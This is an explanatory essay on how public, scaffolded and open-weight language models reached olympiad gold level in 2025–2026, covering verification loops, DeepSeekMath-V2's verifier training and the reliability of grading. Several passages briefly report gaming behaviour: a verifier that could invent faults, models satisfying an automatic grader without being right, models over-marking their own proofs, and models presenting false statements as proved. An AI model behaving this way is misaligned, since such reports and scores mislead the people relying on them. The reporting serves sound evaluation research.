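Yichen Huang and Lin Yang made such an improvement without training anything. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, put Google's public model through a loop with six steps:

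1. The model writes a solution. The prompt puts rigour ahead of getting the answer, and tells the model to present partial results if it can't find a full proof.
2. The model reviews its draft and tries to improve it. Gemini 2.5 Pro could spend at most 32,768 tokens on thinking in one call, and it almost always ran out during step 1. The second call gives it the same allowance again.
3. A different prompt sets the model to work as a grader. It goes through the proof step by step and writes a bug report, but must not repair anything. Each entry is either a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a justification gap, where the conclusion may be right but the reasoning is incomplete.
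4. The model checks the bug report and deletes any mistaken complaints. This step is optional.
5. The model revises the proof using the report. If it disagrees with a complaint, it rewrites the passage to prevent the misunderstanding. The new version returns to step 3.
6. The program accepts a proof that passes the check five times. It rejects one that still has critical errors or major gaps after many rounds.

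Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure repeatedly until a solution came through. The model had no web search and could not run code.

The verifier makes mistakes, so a proof has to pass five times in a row. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the verifier misses a certain error 30% of the time. Five independent checks would all miss it only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). But if the verifier also wrongly rejects a correct proof 20% of the time, that proof has only a 33% chance of passing all five checks, so the loop will often keep revising work that was already right.

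The five checks aren't independent, though, because the same model does all of them, and an error it can't detect will pass every time. Huang and Yang had no measurements of their verifier's accuracy, but they judged from long use that it seldom missed critical errors and sometimes flagged steps that a mathematician would call trivial. Both faults are tolerable in a loop, since the next round may catch a missed error and a needless objection mostly wastes computation.

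### From hints to no hints

The paper went through four versions, and its claim got stronger along the way.

The first appeared on 21 July 2025, two days after OpenAI's announcement and on the same day as Google's. It covered only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model solved Problems 3, 4 and 5 unaided. It solved Problems 1 and 2 after Huang and Yang added hints to the prompt, suggesting induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry (working with coordinates) for Problem 2. The hints were mild, since any trained contestant would consider both methods, but apart from Problem 6, these were the problems on which Gemini had done worst in MathArena's test. The three unaided proofs were worth 21 points, which is bronze level.

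Huang and Yang argued that the hints only narrowed the search, because a larger system would have tried such standard methods anyway. They supported this in the third version of their paper, dated 31 July, by deleting the hints, changing nothing else in the code and still obtaining proofs of both problems, though only after more sampling. This is the fairer date for the result, and it falls twelve days after the announcement instead of two.

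The fourth version followed on 1 October. It added Grok 4 and GPT-5, each of which solved the same five problems without hints. (xAI had supplied free computation for the Grok runs.)

All three models failed on Problem 6. Gemini's solution correctly showed that 4,048 tiles are enough, but its proof that fewer would not work was wrong, since the minimum is 2,112. The proof assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares, but a tile that covers several rows can be to the left of one row's uncovered square and to the right of another's.

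A loop of this kind is poorly suited to that sort of mistake, because it keeps repairing the proof even when the statement itself is false. The MathArena team later tested this directly in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) by altering theorems from new research papers to make them false and asking models to prove them. A full score meant never presenting a false statement as proved. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.8% on its own and 34.8% with a shortened version of Huang and Yang's loop. The Chinese model GLM 5.1 improved only from 12.1% to 12.5% with the loop. The team found in the transcripts that the models mostly tried to patch their flawed proofs instead of questioning the claim.

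Huang and Yang don't report that anyone outside the project graded the IMO proofs. They published the proofs word for word as their main evidence, so any reader can check them. They also report an accuracy of about 85.7%, which would be 36 points. Five perfect proofs earn only 35, and they don't explain the extra point.

The lack of an outside grader matters because some models mark their own work too generously. When MathArena compared model graders with human ones on the 2026 USAMO, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own proofs 85.7%, while the humans gave them 74.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave itself 58.9%, against the humans' 47.0%. Favoring its own work doesn't fully explain Gemini's high marks, since it overrated Claude's proofs by even more. Only GPT-5.4 came within a point of the human marks for all three models. An expert could quickly refute five complete proofs of fairly easy olympiad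 problems if they were wrong, so the result probably stands, but it has weaker support than Google's score or a proof checked in Lean.

### How much of the gain came from the loop?

Huang and Yang compare their 85.7% with MathArena's scores for the same three models, which they give as 38.1% for GPT-5, 31.6% for Gemini and 21.4% for Grok 4. (Balunovic and colleagues give Grok 4 only 5.0 points, or 11.9%; the 21.4% is a figure that Huang and Yang took from MathArena's website. Both are below bronze.)

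Both sides of this comparison use the same model, so the gain can't come from a larger model or better training. But the two sides differ in more than one way.

One difference between the tests is how they counted results. MathArena averaged four runs, successful or not, which estimates how a model will do on a typical try. Huang and Yang ran their loop until it worked and published the successes, which shows that a model can succeed at all.

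Huang and Yang's loop and MathArena's baseline may also have used different amounts of computation. The baseline's 32 drafts could use up to about a million thinking tokens per answer, before any judging. A proof that passed every check the first time in Huang and Yang's loop would need only seven calls (one draft, one improvement and five checks), or at most about 230,000 tokens. In practice, most proofs needed revision and many runs failed. Huang and Yang don't give the totals, so their loop may have used less computation than the baseline or many times more.

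OpenAI released GPT-5 about three weeks after the contest, so its training data could in principle have included the solutions. Balunovic and colleagues think training takes too long for new problems to be included within days, and three weeks is also a short time. The concern about training data doesn't apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which makes it the best of the three cases.

MathArena then ran a much better test, using Huang and Yang's published code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students held after the code was public. Two members of the team wrote marking schemes for the ten problems and checked each other's grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the loop, which would have placed it third among 434 participants, and 57.7% without it, which would have placed it 92nd. The entry without the loop was again the best of 32 attempts, according to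 *Beyond Benchmarks*, so the loop was compared with a serious alternative. Because the problems were new and a separate team ran the code and graded both entries, this is the best evidence that the loop itself substantially improves results.

Google found smaller gains on harder problems. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style problems with a basic and an advanced part. Human experts graded the proofs.

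| System | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's loop | 69.5% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the public version | 83.8% | 37.6% |
| Gemini Deep Think, the version that won gold | 89.0% | 65.7% |

The advanced part mixes problems from different sources. The loop raised Gemini's score from 33.3% to 52.4% on problems from the 2025 USAMO, but only from 15.9% to 17.5% on newly written ones. The new problems may have been harder, or Gemini may have seen solutions to the USAMO ones. Google's team may also have run the loop fewer times per problem than its inventors did.

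A public model run in a loop solved the same five 2025 IMO problems as the system Google had entered, but most of Google's lead in capability remained. Google's system scored 41 percentage points higher on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench.

Scaffolds improved, however. In February 2026, *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) tested a new scaffold on the same benchmark, again using publicly available Gemini models. With the same base model, it scored more than twice as high as Huang and Yang's loop under expert grading, on about a tenth of the budget. Its best run beat Google's gold-winning system from July 2025. Most of the paper's scores came from an automatic grader, and the paper warns that where this grader disagrees with human experts, the model may have learned to satisfy the grader without being right. The comparisons above use the human experts' scores.

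### A third claim of five problems

Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, report solving five of six IMO problems with a similar loop. One copy of GPT-5 writes proofs and another looks for faults in them, for up to a fixed number of rounds. To get a stronger guarantee than Huang and Yang had, they have the first copy translate each accepted proof into Lean. A person then compares the premises and conclusion in Lean with the original problem, and Lean checks the proof.

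This design is sensible because it guards against Lean certifying a proof of the wrong statement, and the person has to read only the statement, however long the proof is. It guarantees only the Lean proof, so the English version could still contain a mistake that the translation happened to avoid.

Le Duc and Liberti had not finished checking the proofs in the 7 November 2025 version of their paper. It opens with a warning that readers should not yet take any of the proofs as correct, because translating them into Lean was taking much longer than expected and human experts were still reviewing them. Until that work is done, the five problems show only that proofs written by one copy of GPT-5 passed another copy's checks, so they shouldn't count as an independent gold-level result.

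### Public models without a scaffold

Most people who use a model don't build a loop that runs it repeatedly, so they can get olympiad-level proofs only when a model they can buy writes them on the first attempt.

Google was the first to come close to offering the public a model with gold-level performance. In August 2025 it gave subscribers a weaker version of Deep Think, the mode that had scored 35 on the IMO the month before. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* puts the subscribers' version at bronze level on the 2025 IMO and reports that it did not solve the problems that needed more creativity or more intricate proofs. Google paid for this evaluation, but Epoch AI kept editorial control. The results on IMO-ProofBench also show a large gap between the two versions. Public access to gold-level performance came several months after the August release.

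The next big test on new problems was the USAMO of March 2026. For comparison, when MathArena's graders marked models' solutions to the 2025 USAMO for *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), every model did poorly and only Gemini 2.5 Pro stood out at all. The best model released before the 2025 contest scored just under 5%.

In 2026 MathArena ran each model four times per problem and no longer picked the best of 32. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each graded the proofs, which were first rewritten in a standard format to make it harder to favour one model's style. If the three marks were close, the lowest counted. Otherwise the three models graded the proof again with access to one another's reasoning. The team then reviewed every solution by hand, but for the long algebraic proofs in geometry they relied on the grading models to find the errors and focused on penalising them consistently.

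GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47.0%. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, after the problems were public, scored 98.2%.

IMO medal cutoffs don't apply to the USAMO, but they allow a rough comparison. The gold cutoff was 83% of the marks at the 2025 IMO and 69% in 2026. GPT-5.4 scored above both cutoffs, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between them, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored below both. With only 24 proofs per model, MathArena's usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives Gemini a range of about 57% to 92%, so the result is too uncertain to show whether it was at gold level. MathArena's team advises against using such small contests to rank models.

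| Developer | Earlier public model below gold level | First gold-level result for a public model in these tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 16 of 42 on IMO 2025 | March 2026: GPT-5.4, 95.2% on the USAMO |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: bronze level on IMO 2025 | Borderline in March 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro, 74.4% on the USAMO |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6: 47.0% on the 2026 USAMO | Summer 2026: Claude Fable 5, all six problems of IMO 2026 |
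| xAI | Grok 4: 5 of 42 on IMO 2025 | None |

Anthropic's entry comes from the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), in which AutoFyn's developers ran Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's standard coding agent, a kind of scaffold, though a general one that comes with the product. Other models audited the proofs, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits.

The public waited about eight months, from July 2025 to March 2026, for an OpenAI model that could do olympiad-level mathematics without a special scaffold. A determined user with a paid Gemini account could have generated five IMO proofs by the end of July 2025 using Huang and Yang's free code.

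The dates in the table are the latest possible ones, because new contests are far apart. OpenAI, for example, had already released GPT-5.2 in December. xAI's entry may be blank only because these teams didn't test a newer Grok on new proof problems.

Independent testers also make mistakes that lower a model's score, and MathArena is unusually open about its own. Claude Opus 4.6 did badly on one set of hard problems because it kept running out of tokens. The team fixed this by switching on an outdated setting, despite a software warning against using it. Gemini 3 Flash was giving up early because the prompt contained the phrase "think step by step". The team has fixed these errors, but some had been on the public leaderboard for a while. A developer testing its own model is less likely to make such errors, but has more reason to make ones that raise the score.

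Later models probably needed the loop less because they could do more of the work in a single call. Step 2 existed largely because Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its limit of 32,768 thinking tokens. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could write up to 128,000 tokens in one response. Developers had also kept training their models to reason, and some trained verifiers specifically for proofs, as DeepSeek did in 2025.

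Scaffolds still helped the weaker models most. In AutoFyn's test on the 2026 IMO, the same scaffold added 2.0 points to the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.3 points to GLM 5.2's, raising it from 20.7 to 32.0. Claude Fable 5 already had a full score without it. None of the weaker models solved Problem 3 in 18 runs with either the scaffold or the developers' own agents.

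## Chinese laboratories and the first open-weight model at gold level

In Huang and Yang's loop, the same general model wrote the proofs and checked them for faults, and nobody had trained it specifically to judge proofs. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, first trained a model to judge proofs and then used it to train a prover. It released DeepSeekMath-V2 on 27 November 2025 and reported a gold-level score of 35 on that year's IMO. This was the first gold-level score reported for an open-weight model, so the open-weight lag was 131 days from OpenAI's announcement.

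DeepSeek-Math-V2 has 685 billion parameters and takes up 689 gigabytes (Willison, 2025). Its Apache 2 licence lets anyone use and modify it, even commercially. DeepSeek described its training method in detail, and other developers have since built on it.

### Why right answers don't teach proof

Developers usually improved a model's mathematics by rewarding it whenever its final answer matched the known one. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, object that a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning or luck. In the tile problem from the 2025 IMO, a model could guess a formula from a few small grids, arrive at 2,112 and receive the full reward without proving anything, while an IMO coordinator would give it hardly any marks. Problem 2 that year had no final answer to match, since it asked only for a proof that a certain line touches a certain circle.

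Models trained this way are also poor judges of proofs, and often accept ones with obvious flaws. This limits a loop of drafting and checking, which stops as soon as the checker accepts a proof. When Shao and colleagues asked a model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even where a separate verifier easily found errors. The model could fix those errors once the verifier had listed them.

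"DeepSeekMath-V2" gives reasons to think that a model could learn to judge proofs better. People can find a mistake in a proof without a reference solution, and a proof is probably right if repeated checks find no fault. The paper also cites Google's gold score as an "existence proof" that language models can verify complex proofs. Google had not published its training method in any detail, but rivals could see from its announcement that this approach was worth the money.

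### Training a judge, and a judge of the judge

DeepSeek's researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website where contestants discuss competition problems. They favoured olympiads, team selection tests and problems from after 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs, which tended to be brief and careless, so the researchers had the model revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound argument with small errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw.

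The verifier is a language model that reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and scores the proof on the same scale the experts used. During training, its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts' score. If the experts gave a proof 0.5 and the verifier gave it 1, the reward was 0.5.

Because this reward depends only on the score, a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof a 0 gets the full reward even if it makes up the faults it lists. Such a verifier would be useless in a loop, since the prover would try to fix the made-up faults and leave the real ones in place.

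To stop the verifier from inventing faults, DeepSeek trained a second model, which it calls a meta-verifier. Experts rated a set of the verifier's reports on whether the faults were real and justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to give the same ratings. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a report with a correct score but invented faults could earn nothing.

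The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier had also supplied part of the verifier's reward, some of the gain may only mean that the verifier had learned to write reports that the meta-verifier rated highly.

As the prover improved, its errors became subtler and the experts needed longer to find them. DeepSeek gradually replaced the experts with an automatic procedure:

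1. The verifier examines each new proof many times.
2. Whenever a report lists a fault, the meta-verifier checks that report several times and a majority decides whether it stands.
3. If enough of the reports with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score.
4. If no complaint stands, the proof gets a 1. DeepSeek throws out the unclear cases or sends them to the experts.

This works because checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, the procedure supplied all the labels. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with the experts' judgement, but they give no rate of agreement. If the procedure is as good as they believe, a developer needs expert markers only to get started and mostly needs computing power after that.

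### The reward for an honest self-assessment

The prover starts out as a copy of the verifier. It has to write a proof and then assess it in the same format that the verifier uses. Its reward is

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The verifier assigns the proof score. The self-assessment score is the meta-verifier's rating of the written assessment multiplied by 1 minus the absolute difference between the prover's own score and the verifier's. The table gives some examples, all assuming a rating of 1.

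| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 1 (correct) | 0 | 0.76 + 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 (small errors) | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 (small errors) | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 (wrong) | 0 | 0 + 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 (wrong) | 1 | 0 + 0 | 0.00 |

A wrong proof scores 0.24 if the prover reports the error and zero if it calls the proof correct. If every proof is either right or wrong, calling one correct gives the higher expected score only when it is more likely right than wrong. Writing bad proofs and reporting their errors is still a poor strategy, because 0.24 is far below the 1.00 for a correct proof with a correct assessment. The prover scores highest by finding and repairing errors before it answers.

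DeepSeek's prompt makes the same point more bluntly: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

Unlike formal proving, this method can reward a flawed proof. If the verifier can't detect an error, the proof earns the full reward, and training then makes errors of that kind more likely.

### Sixty-four proofs, sixty-four checks

For the contest problems, the trained model both wrote and checked the proofs. It first wrote 64 proofs of a problem and checked each one 64 times. In each later round, the program kept the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with eight reports from its checks, preferring reports that described a fault. The model then wrote one revision for each pair, or 512 per round. The search ended after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 checks.

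A problem that ran to the limit would take 8,192 revisions. If each revision also got 64 checks, the total would be more than half a million, whereas Huang and Yang's loop accepted a proof after five checks.

Requiring a proof to pass all 64 checks also works only if the verifier almost never rejects a correct proof. If it wrongly rejected correct proofs 5% of the time, and the checks were independent, a correct proof would have only a 4% chance of passing all 64. At 1%, the chance would be 53%. The meta-verifier therefore probably did more than make the reports more useful. Without it, the search might rarely have accepted a finished proof. Shao and colleagues report that for every problem the model fully solved, its proof passed all 64 checks. For the problems it failed to solve, it usually identified the real faults in its attempts.

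DeepSeek also tried a search that used less compute on 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, the pool from which the Jury picks the contest problems. The model worked on each problem in 32 separate threads, with up to seven revisions in each. The average proof got substantially better with more revisions, and the proofs the model itself rated highest were much better than the average. The model's own verifier graded both this test and a comparison on 91 easier problems, in which DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category. Neither test is strong evidence of how the model compares with its rivals, because DeepSeek had trained its prover to score well with that verifier, and OpenAI and Google had not.

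### The scores, and who gave them

| Contest | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | Problems 1 to 5 | 83.3% (35 of 42) |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024 | Four of six, part of a fifth | 73.8% (93 of 126) |
| Putnam 2024 | Eleven of twelve, small errors in the other | 98.3% (118 of 120) |

The CMO is China's national championship for school students. The best human score on the 2024 Putnam was 90.

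Shao and colleagues write that "mathematical experts" marked the highest-scoring proof for each problem. They don't name the experts or say how many there were, and the IMO wasn't involved in the marking. The result is therefore less certain than Google's, and probably a little less certain than OpenAI's, for which three former medallists marked each proof independently. *DeepSeekMath-V2* also gives no running times. OpenAI's and Google's models worked within the students' time limit, and DeepSeek's search of up to 16 rounds may well have taken longer.

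DeepSeek's own experts marked DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs on IMO-ProofBench using Google's guidelines. The model scored higher on the basic part than the version of Deep Think that had won gold, and DeepSeek describes it as competitive on the advanced part. The two companies' markers may differ by a few points, but that is unlikely to account for a result this close to Google's.

All three contests had ended, and their solutions were online, before DeepSeek tested the model. DeepSeek built it on a base model from September 2025, two months after the IMO, and took its 17,503 training problems from a website that collects olympiad papers. *DeepSeekMath-V2* does not describe any step to remove the test problems from that set.

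It is hard to tell how much this inflated the scores. The prover learned from proofs it had written itself, so an overlap in that collection would have given it practice on a problem but no solution to copy. Full solutions are more likely to have been in the base model's much larger training text. But the model failed Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO even though its solution was as public as the others, which suggests that the model wasn't mainly reciting. The score is consistent with the model's other results, so it is probably about right, but it is weaker evidence than a result on a new exam would be.

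### Was it the first gold-level system open to the public?

DeepSeekMath-V2 was arguably also the first gold-level system of any kind that the public could use. OpenAI and Google had each built one at least four months earlier, but neither had put it on sale.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but it was not the model whose IMO result the company had announced in July. Alexander Wei had stressed that the two were different on the day of the announcement, in a post reproduced in Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*. GPT-5 then scored 16 of 42 in MathArena's test. OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2*, published on 11 December 2025, presented GPT-5.2 as the company's strongest model so far for mathematics and science. OpenAI does not seem to have ever identified a public model as the one from July.

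GPT-5.2 may still have been at gold level. By January 2026 its Pro version had proved several of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), though these count as easy targets and some already had solutions in the literature. The March 2026 USAMO was the first independent test on which an OpenAI model clearly performed at gold level.

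On 1 August 2025, Google released a faster variation of its gold-winning Deep Think model to subscribers of its $250-a-month plan (Willison, 2025, *Deep Think in the Gemini app*). Google's Logan Kilpatrick first announced it as the gold-winning model itself, then corrected himself in a post that Willison quotes. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* reports that the faster version reached bronze level in the company's own evaluation, and that the gold version takes hours to work on a hard problem. Google gave the gold version to a small group of mathematicians and academics.

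Subscribers got Gemini 3 Deep Think on 4 December, a week after DeepSeek's release. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, describes it as building on the variants that had won gold, but gives no IMO score for it. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, published in February 2026, contains the company's first claim of gold level on the 2025 IMO for a version that subscribers could use.

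| Date | System | Who could use it | Level on IMO 2025, and who judged it | Days since 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2025 | Huang and Yang's loop on Gemini 2.5 Pro, without hints | Anyone with a paid account | Five problems; no outside grader | 12 |
| 1 August 2025 | Gold version of Deep Think | A small group of mathematicians and academics | 35 points; IMO coordinators | 13 |
| 1 August 2025 | Faster Deep Think | Google's top-tier subscribers | Bronze; Google | 13 |
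| 27 November 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2 | Anyone with the hardware | 35 points; unnamed experts | 131 |
| 4 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Google's top-tier subscribers | No score given | 138 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI's customers | No score given | 145 |
| February 2026 | Upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think | Google's top-tier subscribers | Gold; Google | About 200 |

If only models count, DeepSeek was first. But almost four months earlier, anyone could have rented Gemini 2.5 Pro and run a free scaffold on it to get proofs of the same five problems (top row of the table). *SciAgent* (2025), which coordinates several AI agents, also reported 36 of 42 points on the same exam earlier in November, and Harmonic was already giving some users early access to its Lean prover.

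DeepSeekMath-V2 also got its 35 points through a scaffold, one that used far more compute, so its result is not a good reason to dismiss scaffolds as a trick. Someone who downloads the model and asks it an olympiad question once should not expect gold-level work.

Results on other problems answer the objection better. On the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's loop had scored far below Google's gold-winning system, while DeepSeekMath-V2 came close to it. DeepSeek's model therefore roughly matched the ability of July's best systems, whereas Gemini with the loop could match their score on one fairly easy exam.

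The public could get gold-level answers to the 2025 paper within 12 days, and a system about as good as Google's July entry within 131 days. DeepSeek's claim to be first is true of the second milestone.

Google can change or withdraw Gemini and see how people use it, but DeepSeek can do none of this to a copy of its model that someone has downloaded. Running a downloaded copy is expensive, though. The weights alone would fill the memory of nine 80-gigabyte data-centre chips, and the thousands of revisions would require further computation. For most people in late 2025, a Gemini account and a program that called the model in a loop remained more practical.

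Google DeepMind (2026) reported that by 11 February 2026 Deep Think was scoring up to 90% on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench when it had enough test-time compute. DeepSeek had taken 131 days to reach the July level, and 76 days later Deep Think was about 24 percentage points above that level.

### Three more Chinese results

Like DeepSeek, Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay, came close to gold level. It released the weights of its model Ring-1T in October 2025. The model has a trillion parameters, of which about 50 billion are active at a time. Its developers' paper, *Every Step Evolves* (2025), is dated 22 October, 95 days after OpenAI's announcement.

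Inside a scaffold that coordinates several agents, Ring-1T solved Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5 of the 2025 IMO on its first attempt, without running code. Those four solutions are worth 28 points, the silver cutoff. On its third attempt it produced a nearly complete proof of Problem 2; a complete proof would have raised its score to 35. The paper's introduction describes the partial proof as part of a single submission, which doesn't match its results section. On Problem 6 the model gave 4,048, the same wrong answer as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers name no outside grader.

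Ring-1T is a useful comparison because its mathematical training rewarded outcomes that a program could check, without a trained judge of proofs. It still produced four complete proofs, so Shao and colleagues may overstate the limits of this method for teaching proof. But Problem 2, which kept Ring-1T from gold, was the only problem on the exam that required only a proof, with no answer to find. This fits their argument, although Problem 2 was also the only geometry problem, and language models without a geometry program often struggle with those.

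DeepSeek soon brought the new skill to a general model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), published in December, introduces a variant called Speciale, which DeepSeek trained with the data and reward method of DeepSeekMath-V2 and also on programming and other kinds of reasoning. Speciale scored 35 on the 2025 IMO with the same kind of search, without tools and, by DeepSeek's account, within the contest's time limits. DeepSeek names no outside grader for the mathematics. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which presents a later and much smaller model, describes Speciale as the first open-weight model at gold level in both mathematics and informatics.

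The most rigorously graded Chinese result came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose system Intern-S1-MO officially entered the 2025 China Mathematical Olympiad. It worked on new problems under the students' time limit, and human experts marked its answers by the students' standards. *Long-horizon Reasoning Agent for Olympiad-Level Mathematical Problem Solving* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system scored 102 of 126, above the gold threshold of 78.

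Intern-S1-MO works in rounds. One agent tries to solve the problem, a second condenses the attempt into lemmas, and a third checks each lemma several times and gives it a confidence score based on how many checks it passed. The next round starts from the stored lemmas, so the system can work on a problem for much longer than the model's memory would allow in a single attempt. ByteDance's Seed-Prover also stores lemmas, but Lean verifies them, while Intern-S1-MO's lemmas are in ordinary language and can be wrong. At the CMO, the system ran 256 attempts in parallel for up to 12 rounds, followed by up to 24 rounds of corrections.

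Here too the developers trained a model with a judge of proofs as part of the reward. They also measured what each part contributed, on 14 problems from the CMO's preliminary round with their own automatic grader:

| Version of the system | Score (of 260) |
|---|---|
| One round only | 178.0 |
| Several rounds with stored lemmas | 201.7 |
| Confidence scores for lemmas added | 203.0 |
| Final proofs checked and revised | 215.2 |
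| Extra reinforcement learning added | 232.4 |

The scaffold added about 37 points and the extra training about 17. Most of the gain therefore came from the scaffold, which a rival can copy from a published description without training anything.

The laboratory's claim about the IMO is much weaker. Intern-S1-MO scored 26 of 35 on the five non-geometry problems of the 2025 exam, counting the best of four tries and using the automatic grader. Gao and colleagues call this silver level and compare it with 21 points, apparently the silver cutoff of 28 minus the seven points for the geometry problem, Problem 2. That comparison assumes the system would have earned full marks on Problem 2, which it skipped. A contestant with 26 points in total would have won bronze.

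| System | IMO 2025 | CMO 2025 | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-1T | 28 of 42 | Not reported | No outside grader named |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 35 of 42 | Not reported (93 of 126 in 2024) | Unnamed experts |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 35 of 42 | 102 of 126 | No outside grader named |
| Intern-S1-MO | 26 of 35, without geometry | 102 of 126 | IMO: its own program; CMO: human experts, officially |

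Speciale and Intern-S1-MO both scored 102 points on the 2025 CMO, where each problem is worth 21. Intern-S1-MO solved four problems perfectly and got 9 points on each of the other two. Speciale solved one problem perfectly, got 18 points on each of four others for nearly complete solutions with small faults, and got 9 on the remaining one. DeepSeek tested Speciale on an English version of the exam outside the contest, and a stricter or more lenient marker could have changed the four scores of 18.

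Despite these scores, *DeepSeek-V3.2* argues that the gap between open and proprietary models was widening, and attributes this partly to open developers spending less on reinforcement learning. Speciale beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro on a set of olympiad problems with checkable answers, 84.5% to 83.3%, but generated 2.5 times as many tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many subjects, it scored 30.6% against Gemini's 37.7%.

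## Smaller models and published training recipes

DeepSeekMath-V2 had 685 billion parameters. About four months after its release, the chip company Nvidia reported the same score on the 2025 IMO for a model with 30 billion. In September 2026, another Nvidia team published *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) and released the models, training data and code behind a much larger system. That system scored 30 points at the 2026 IMO, one above the gold cutoff. The IMO's own graders marked its solutions.

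The table lists the main open releases in order. Most of these models use only some of their parameters for each token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs, and the number used per token roughly determines how much computation each token takes. At two bytes per parameter, 30 billion parameters take up about 60 gigabytes, which fits on a single data-centre chip. DeepSeekMath-V2 needed nine chips.

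| Release | System | Parameters (active) | Proof training data | Test-time compute | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | Nomos 1 | 30 billion (3 billion) | Not published | Three hours per exam session, 32 requests at a time | Putnam 2025: 87 of 120 | One former top-200 Putnam contestant |
| February 2026 | QED-Nano | 4 billion (all) | Up to 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2 | 2 million tokens per problem | IMO-ProofBench: 56.9%; no IMO total | Gemini 3 Pro |
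| March 2026 | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 30 billion (3 billion) | 816,000 proofs and checks by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 128 first drafts, 64 checks of each, up to 8 rounds | IMO 2025: 35 of 42 | One former IMO gold medallist; a model for Problem 2 |
| April 2026 or later | SU-01 | 30 billion (3 billion) | 338,000 solutions, checks and revisions by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, not all in mathematics | Up to 10 runs of 30 rounds | IMO 2025 and USAMO 2026: 35 of 42 each | Human experts |
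| September 2026 | Nvidia's open recipe | 550 billion (55 billion) | 415,000 proofs, revisions and checks, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the prover | 385 million tokens per problem on average | IMO 2026: 30 of 42 | IMO graders |

### Three small models, December to March

Nous Research, a start-up in San Francisco, released Nomos 1 three days after the 2025 Putnam. The model is an open-weight Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba that Nous Research trained further on writing proofs. *Nomos*, Nous Research's free scaffold, sends the model 32 requests at a time. Each request covers one of the problems with the fewest perfect marks so far, and the model writes a solution and marks it out of 7. Near the end of the three-hour limit, the scaffold groups the solutions to each problem by their conclusion, keeps the group that the model judges correct and picks one solution from it in a knockout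 tournament.

Nomos 1 scored 87 of 120 points this way. The Qwen model it came from scored 24 under the same conditions, according to Nous Research's web page for the model, *nomos-1*. Both used the same scaffold, so the extra training must account for the difference. VentureBeat reports that the grader marked anonymised scripts, and repeats the company's comparison that 87 points would have ranked second among 3,988 contestants in 2024. But Nomos 1 took the 2025 exam, on which the best student reportedly scored 110, compared with 90 the year before. Nous Research published the weights without a detailed account of the training, so other developers can run the model but can't easily reproduce its training.

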